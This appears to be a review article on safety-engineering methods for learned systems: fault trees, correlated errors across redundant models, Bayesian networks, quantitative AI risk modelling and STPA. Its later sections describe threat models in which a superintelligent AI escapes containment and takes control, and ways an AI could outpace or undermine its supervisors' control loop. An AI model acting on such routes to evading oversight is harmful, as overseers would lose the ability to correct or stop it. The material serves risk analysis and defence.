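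A further test looks for dependence between the two channels. An algorithm marks the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two patterns of pixels are statistically independent. If they are, Gleirscher and colleagues infer that the channels' misses are independent too. Otherwise, the developers retrain the network or change its structure.

That inference seems doubtful. One channel might rely on an obstacle's outline and the other on its texture, and dusk could hide both. The test could also raise a false alarm, because two accurate channels should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle. Counting how often both channels miss the same obstacle would be more direct.

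Gleirscher and colleagues consider miss rates between 2% and 10% per channel, because they found no reason in published results to expect less than 2%. At 4%, a module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of obstacles. They assume that the train meets an obstacle or degraded images twice a day, so one module would fail 2/24 × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ for this product, but either figure is hundreds of times over the limit.

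They therefore use three modules and brake the train unless all three agree. An obstacle now goes unreported only if all six channels miss it:

2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is almost 300 times below the limit, but it rests on several assumptions:

- Each channel misses 4% of the obstacles that the train meets in service.
- Obstacles or degraded images occur twice a day.
- The two channels in a module miss obstacles independently.
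- The three modules, which differ in training and software, also miss independently.
- At least one channel notices fog, snow or a sandstorm, so that the train stops.
- The conventional hardware and software contain no remaining design faults.

The result depends heavily on how independent the modules are. If all three shared 5% of their misses, the rate would be about 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 67 times the limit. To stay within the limit, they could share no more than about 1 miss in 1,300. Testers could check a single module's figure of 0.0016 with tens of thousands of images, but the predicted figure for all three together is 4 in a billion, which is far too small to confirm by counting.

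Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that the European railway standard accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, and they use a newer standard for autonomous products instead. They calculate the rate of missed obstacles but not of false alarms. A false alarm from any of the six channels could stop the train, so an operator would need that rate too.

### How often different models err together

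Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured shared errors on images from a driving simulator. They counted the objects, real or falsely reported, that every detector in a group got wrong. In one experiment, they gave the same image to up to five different neural networks. In another, they gave one network images from up to five cameras mounted side by side. The last column below shows the shared errors expected if the detectors erred independently and each erred as often as the first.

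| Detectors | Shared errors, different models | Shared errors, one model with different cameras | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 15.5% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 13.3% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 9.7% | 0.03% |

Each added model reduces the shared errors, but by far less than multiplying the individual error rates predicts. With five models, shared errors are roughly 160 times as common as they would be if the models failed independently. Models with similar designs share more errors. Two networks from the YOLO family had about 16% of errors in common, while FCOS and SSD, which differ in design, had 7%. All of these detectors are neural networks, so the train's mixture of learned and conventional processing might do better, but it would have to do far better to justify multiplying error rates across six channels.

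The same problem arises when developers use one language model to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when different companies had built them. The 60% figure can't be used directly in an AND gate because it covers only questions that both models got wrong, but it does indicate how often comparing their answers would miss a shared error.

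A majority vote may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went to a popular wrong option.

Redundancy can still help when failures are not independent. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, showed that 27 programs written separately by students to the same specification did not fail independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if failures were independent. Even so, taking the majority vote of three programs cut the mean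 number of failures from 387 to 131.

Most of the benefit came from outvoting bad programs. The worst program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three only 419 times. Many of the programs calculated the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle enclosing them, and a vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

### Causes that affect several branches

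An engineer who knows about a shared cause can put it in the fault tree under both branches. But AND and OR gates can't easily express that one condition merely makes another more likely. For such cases, Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) recommend causal Bayesian networks in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*. In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects, and each effect has a table of its probabilities under every combination of its causes.

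Gansch and colleagues compared a fault tree with a Bayesian network for a car with two sensors, using constructed data. One sensor performs worse with small or hidden objects, and the other performs worse in dense traffic or with distant objects. The fault tree treats all four conditions as independent. In the Bayesian network, dense traffic also hides objects, so it can affect both sensors at once. Gansch and colleagues calculated how much the probability that both sensors miss an object changes with the probability of each condition. The value for hidden objects (occlusion) rose from 3.36 × 10⁻⁴ in the fault tree to 4.39 × 10⁻⁴ in the network, which moved occlusion from third place to first.

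The higher value overstates how much fixing occlusion would help, because hidden objects are partly a sign of dense traffic, which would still impair the other sensor. Based on correlation, eliminating heavy occlusion would appear to reduce misses by a factor of 1.33, but the causal calculation gives 1.20.

A simpler example shows how correlation can lead to a harmful design. In another constructed dataset, a camera misses 5.5% of objects overall but only about 4.8% in bright images. Most bright images come from sunny days, when the camera performs well anyway, and within each kind of weather, medium brightness gives the fewest misses. An engineer who looked only at the correlation might brighten every image before the detector receives it. Doing so raised the overall miss rate to 5.66%, while shifting images towards medium brightness lowered it to 5.39%.

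The differences are small, and Gansch and colleagues have yet to validate the approach on data from a real system. The engineer also has more work to do, because the tables grow quickly as causes are added and the arrows have to be right. A wrong arrow could mislead as badly as a false assumption of independence.

### Fault trees for catastrophic AI risk

Some researchers apply these methods to accidents that have never happened. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a global catastrophe in which an AI far more intelligent than humans takes control. Six conditions must all hold:

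- An AI can reach that level by repeatedly improving itself.
- People build the initial AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Preventing any one of these would prevent the catastrophe, so the tree helps find places to intervene even though Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities. In places they could not settle on a gate and wrote "AND/OR?". For example, they did not know whether safe goals require measures both before and during the AI's self-improvement, or whether either would be enough. If each set of measures had an independent 10% chance of failing, the attempt to give the AI safe goals would fail 1% of the time under an AND gate (either set is enough) and 19% under an OR gate (both are required).

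The six conditions also depend on one another. Barrett and Baum cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that nobody could deter an AI that had a decisive advantage over humanity. If Bostrom is right, deterrence is almost certain to fail once containment has failed. Multiplying by a lower probability of failed deterrence, estimated separately, would then understate the risk.

Barrett and Baum wanted later researchers to add numbers, carefully. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a way to do this in six steps:

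1. Choose representative scenarios.
2. Break each one into measurable parameters.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how an AI with given scores would change each parameter.
6. Combine the estimates.

Murray and colleagues calculate risk as the frequency of attempts, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so the probabilities of the steps combine as under an AND gate. Experts give ranges instead of single numbers, and a computer repeatedly draws a value from each range to build a distribution of the total harm. Murray and colleagues have applied the method mainly to cyberattacks, where the result might be the probability that annual damage exceeds a given sum.

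The weak point is the probabilities of the basic events, because most of these events have no failure records. A pump has a maintenance log, and the train's developers can at least test their detectors on images. For a novel AI catastrophe, the probabilities come largely from expert judgement. The simulation shows how the experts' uncertainty affects the total, but not whether their ranges contain the true values. Errors also multiply. If six probabilities under an AND gate are each three times too low, the result is 729 times too low. Experts who share a blind spot could easily err in the same direction.

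Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, list further problems. Most current models assume that their parameters are independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. With ten parameters, someone would have to estimate the dependence between 45 pairs. Most models also describe one attack against a fixed defence, whereas real attackers adapt. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* gives the example of a phishing campaign whose first 100 failures inform the next attempt. Because a model covers only some of the possible scenarios, its total may be a lower bound on the risk, which is of little use to a regulator who needs assurance that the risk stays below a limit.

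Murray and colleagues reply that a number can be proved wrong, unlike a statement that risk will rise "significantly". If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, its makers know they have to revise it. This check works for cybercrime, which causes losses every year, but not for a catastrophe that can happen only once. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model instead. For example, a trial that measures how much an AI helps novice hackers can test the estimate for one step of an attack.

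They also argue that models that give different estimates of a risk may still show that the same countermeasure would reduce it most. This is reassuring only if the models are built on different assumptions about dependence, because in Gansch and colleagues' example, allowing for dependence alone changed which condition ranked first.

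## STPA: finding hazards when no component has failed

A fault tree traces an accident to failures, but some accidents happen without a component failing. In 1999 NASA's Mars Polar Lander was descending when its legs unfolded, and the movement made sensors in its feet briefly signal a touchdown. The onboard computer shut off the descent engines, as its specification required after a landing. The spacecraft was still 40 metres up, and it hit the ground at about 80 km/h. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, points out that every component performed exactly as designed.

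According to the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the false signals were normal behaviour for the legs, but the software requirements did not mention them, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running yet. The programmers had started it early to spread out the processor's workload.

Nancy Leveson objects that FMEA and fault trees divide a system into parts, study each part separately and then combine the results. This works if the parts operate independently, behave the same way alone as together, and do not influence one another through feedback. Those assumptions were close enough to the truth for the electrical and mechanical equipment of the 1960s, but they do not hold for software. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that software, which does not wear out or stop at random, causes accidents by doing what its developers intended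 in a situation where that is unsafe, usually because the requirements were wrong or incomplete.

The argument applies even more strongly to learned components, because training data and a training objective largely replace a written specification. A model can fit the data, meet the objective and still do harm, and Microsoft's definition of unintentional failures covers such cases. Where a written requirement exists, it usually tolerates some errors, so a stop-sign detector can miss a sign in some frames and still meet its specification.

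To find the requirement that was missing on the Mars Polar Lander, someone had to consider the legs, the sensors and the timing of the software together. An FMEA of the development process could treat the requirements as what failed and include a row for "missing requirement", but that row would not identify which requirement was missing.

Leveson describes her approach as an extension of the older assumptions, since parts still break and someone still has to control for that. Thomas, in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, likewise credits the traditional methods with reducing accidents caused by component failures. The handbook reports that in every comparison STPA found all the causes the older methods found, and more, at a much lower cost. That claim isn't settled, which is one reason to use both. The handbook leaves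 out references and points readers to talks at MIT's own workshops on the method, and Leveson wrote in 2026 that scientific comparisons "are beginning". Another reason is that STPA produces no failure rates, so an engineer who has to meet a numerical limit, as with the driverless train, still needs a fault tree.

### The four steps, applied to an emergency brake

Suppose a neural network controls a car's automatic emergency brake. It uses camera images, radar readings and the car's speed to determine when and how hard to brake. Its developers trained it on recordings of ordinary driving.

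The first step is to list the losses, which are the outcomes that the people affected want to avoid, and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the losses are injury to people (L-1) and damage to property (L-2). Two hazards are enough for the example:

- H-1: The car is too close to a person or vehicle ahead for its speed.
- H-2: The car slows sharply on a clear road with traffic close behind.

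Both hazards describe the whole car. "Brake failure" would not qualify, because it is one possible cause of H-1, and an analyst who starts from it may overlook the other causes. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than seven to ten hazards at this stage. The analyst inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "the car must keep a distance from people and vehicles ahead that is safe for its speed". A second constraint can specify what must happen if the car still gets too close.

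In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of the commands and feedback that pass between people and components. The driver can switch the emergency brake off or override it with the accelerator, and a warning tone sounds when the brake is active. The network commands the brakes, and the camera, radar and wheel sensors report the result. Each controller has a process model, which is its representation of the thing it controls. The network's process model has to include whether anything is in the car's path and how fast the gap is closing.

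Missing feedback can cause problems even when all the equipment works. The handbook describes a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose brake pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight forward dip of an aircraft coming to a stop, so pilots kept pressing the pedals.

The third step takes each command and asks how it could lead to a hazard. An unsafe control action can take four forms, and the emergency brake has at least one of each:

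| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The network does not command braking when a pedestrian is in the car's path and the driver is not braking | H-1 |
| Given | The network commands hard braking when the road is clear and another car is close behind | H-2 |
| Mistimed | The network commands braking too late for the car to stop before it reaches a pedestrian | H-1 |
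| Wrong duration | The network releases the brakes while the car is still moving and a pedestrian is still in its path | H-1 |

Each entry names the circumstances, because hard braking is neither safe nor unsafe in itself.

The fourth step looks for loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe command might have no effect. In the last row, the network releases the brakes because its process model changed to "path clear" when the pedestrian dropped below the edge of the camera image as the car drew near. In the training recordings, pedestrians who disappeared from view had almost always reached the pavement, since drivers seldom come within two metres of someone standing in the road. The network therefore learned to treat a pedestrian it could no longer see as having left the road. The camera, the network and the brakes all worked as designed, and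 the fault is a gap in the training data.

The analyst can turn this scenario into requirements. The car could keep braking until it has stopped or the radar confirms that the path is clear, and the developers could add staged approaches to a dummy to the training set. The other kind of loss scenario, such as one where the network brakes correctly but the startled driver overrides it by pressing the accelerator, would need different remedies.

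### DeepSTPA: developers as controllers

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components, most often self-driving vehicles. It identified two gaps. Only two of the papers modelled the system's development as well as its operation, and none analysed anything smaller than a whole learned component, although the cause of an error may lie in one layer of a network.

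Their extension, DeepSTPA, addresses the first gap by adding data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment to the control structure. It treats developers as controllers and their design choices as commands. In the emergency-brake example, the analyst reached the training data only in the fourth step, by asking why the network was wrong. With DeepSTPA, "the developers do not supply recordings of close approaches to pedestrians" would appear in the third step as an unsafe control action. The analyst has to examine every such choice, even if nobody has thought of an accident it might cause.

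Qi and colleagues applied the method to an emergency brake trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. This training needs no prepared dataset, so they replaced data preparation with the design of the simulated scenarios and the reward. In one of their unsafe control actions, a developer leaves a secondary goal out of the reward function. The trained brake may then give wrong commands on the road, and the diagram lets an analyst trace the error to the stage where it began.

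DeepSTPA addresses the second gap by dividing the network into layers and looking for problems in each. For instance, a layer that extracts features from its input may scan it in steps that are too large and pass on too little information. Another problem it lists is a difference between the network's estimate of the best action's future reward and the true value.

This half of the method is less convincing. The size of a scanning step is a design setting, not a command, and saying that the network wrongly estimated future reward mostly repeats that it chose badly. The remedies are also generic. One is to replay past experiences during training, but Qi and colleagues' control structure already includes a store of experiences for that purpose.

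The DeepSTPA paper compares its method with another team's earlier STPA of an emergency brake, and judges that the older method identified hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA "comprehensively". It gives no counts and does not test whether the additional causes led to real errors. It also rates the time, cost and difficulty of DeepSTPA as high. Extending STPA to development still seems worthwhile, and it hardly departs from Leveson and Thomas, who already count development processes among the things that keep a system safe.

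### RL-STPA: testing a drone's learned behaviour

A program trained by reinforcement learning may handle a whole task with one network, from sensor readings to motor commands. An analyst then has no separate navigation or obstacle-avoidance unit to draw in a control structure. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the task instead of the controller.

They keep the first step of STPA unchanged. In the second, they split the mission into phases and build a separate test for each. They write unsafe control actions for each phase, treating a behaviour such as "avoid the obstacle" as a single command. To find loss scenarios, they disturb the simulation with wind, sensor noise or delays and study the flights that go wrong. They use the results to guide the next round of training, then repeat the cycle.

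Their test case was a simulated delivery drone that had to fly through a forest, stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and set down its package within 0.5 metres of a target. After the drone had trained for 20 million steps, they examined how it flew around a single tree in different winds.

| Wind speed | Flights that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
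| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, the drone succeeded in 90% of flights. Senczyszyn and colleagues attributed most of the problems to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong. They classified these under wrong duration, whereas the handbook puts a command of insufficient strength under commands that are given.

The flights in calm air are the best argument for the method. All 20 succeeded, so a conventional evaluation would have given the drone a perfect score, but it had come closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre minimum. In STPA's terms, a hazard had occurred without a loss, though a gust at that moment could have caused a loss.

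Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded from these results that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with winds up to 4.5 m/s. That conclusion is too generous, because 20 successes in 20 flights are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14% at the 95% confidence level, and the drone was already breaking its distance limit in still air. The team added stronger winds to the training and a penalty for flying too close, but has not reported whether the retrained drone did better.

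RL-STPA also loses part of what distinguishes STPA. Analysts who follow the handbook reason from a diagram and can discover a cause nobody has thought to test. Experiments show only the effects of the disturbances that testers choose, which in this case was wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss rare cases and that it finds correlations between conditions and errors but doesn't explain the network's decisions.

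### Loss of control over advanced AI

STPA treats every accident as a loss of control in the engineering sense, so some researchers have used it to study whether people could lose control of advanced AI. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) considered a human who supervises a process containing an AI, and asked how the AI might undermine each part of the control loop. For example, the AI may work faster than its supervisor can follow, or regulators may not have supplied the safety constraints that the supervisor is meant to enforce. They produced a table of prompts for analysts, and stress that each AI might operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard.

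Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to an AI company that uses its own coding agent internally. They reconstructed a typical company from public documents. The controllers in its control structure are the safety and security team, the software engineers and the agent itself, and all three act directly or indirectly on the company's code. One of the eight hazards they identified is that the safeguards do not match the deployed model's capabilities or autonomy. The corresponding constraint requires the safeguards to match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times.

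They set aside fault trees, because a gradual loss of control may not have the clear triggering event these need, and FMEA, because it considers components one by one. Using STPA, they identified delay as a hazard. The safety team may be watching for the right signs and have the authority to stop the agent, but if a warning waits in a queue or a decision needs several approvals, the order arrives too late. No component has failed, so a list of component failures would not include this hazard. Tests of the model alone would not find it either, because the delay is in the organisation.

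These hazards are hypotheses about a composite company, and Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of them occurs in practice. To study how safeguards erode through many small, sensible adjustments, they used a different method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method. Barrett and colleagues cite an earlier application of STPA that found causes unstructured analysis might miss, but they did not compare their own framework with any alternative.

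A more basic doubt is whether STPA, which is built around controllers, suits a system that nobody could control. Barrett and colleagues reply that trying to draw the control structure might show designers that no effective one exists, and therefore that they should not build the system. They leave open whether the method applies to AI far more capable than people.

### What practitioners made of FMEA and STPA

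In the summer of 2022, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about both methods for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022). The interviewees, most of whom worked at large multinationals, assessed machine-learning products for social and ethical risks, such as worse service for some groups of people.

They liked FMEA's fixed order of steps, which resembled the brainstorming about possible harms that some of them already did. They liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what those people stand to lose, and that it examines how a model interacts with its users and with other systems. Several thought STPA would reveal more than one place to intervene. They regarded the methods as complementary, but objected that FMEA gives no guidance on how people interact with the system and that STPA's feedback loops can oversimplify social life.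 Some doubted that anyone could list the functions of a large model or draw a control structure for its interior.

The obstacles interviewees described were mostly within their companies. Product teams earn recognition for launches, and a risk assessment can delay one. Responsibility for datasets shared by several products was often unclear, and the people who found a problem could not always order a fix. STPA was also unfamiliar because few colleagues were used to thinking in terms of systems, and interviewees wanted evidence that it worked before investing in it. One product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person". Many interviewees also wondered how either method could handle a general-purpose model whose eventual uses nobody knows.

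The interviewees were giving first impressions. None was an expert in safety engineering, and the interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA. Their remarks are better evidence about the obstacles inside companies, which they knew from experience, than about how well the methods work.

### No ranking, much labour and a hidden process model

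An FMEA ends with a risk priority number for each failure, but STPA produces a list with no probabilities. Leveson intends this because, in her account, risk depends on how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, not on the odds of a failure. The handbook suggests ranking results by the losses they lead to, but this often does little to distinguish them. All four unsafe control actions of the emergency brake can injure someone, so they would rank equally. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their findings because, without operating data, any estimate would look more precise than it was.

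STPA has taken more effort on learned systems than the handbook's claim suggests. *From Silos to Systems* tried the method on three AI systems. For one, a program that adjusts insulin doses, the lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months. An analysis of image generators took eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts working from the same documents would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for a qualitative method, whose merit is that others can inspect each judgement. Some mistakes, such as labelling a command as feedback, do little damage because the analyst will usually find the same problem in the fourth step. Leaving a controller out of the diagram is more serious, because nobody will ask what it might do wrong. Carlucci and colleagues used a language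 model to propose loss scenarios, and they warn that this too can skew which ones receive attention.

The process model is the hardest part of STPA to apply to learned components. In conventional software, the process model is stored in variables, so an engineer can check whether the program registers that the aircraft has landed. The emergency brake's network has no "path clear" variable. Whatever corresponds to it is spread across the network's weights and internal activity, and an analyst has to infer it from how the car behaves. The difficulty varies with the type of model. *From Silos to Systems* contrasts an interpretable linear model, such as one that warns of sepsis in premature babies, with opaque image generators. For the brake, the analyst could propose that the network treats a hidden pedestrian as being out of the car's path, but would need to test this with a dummy on a test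 track.
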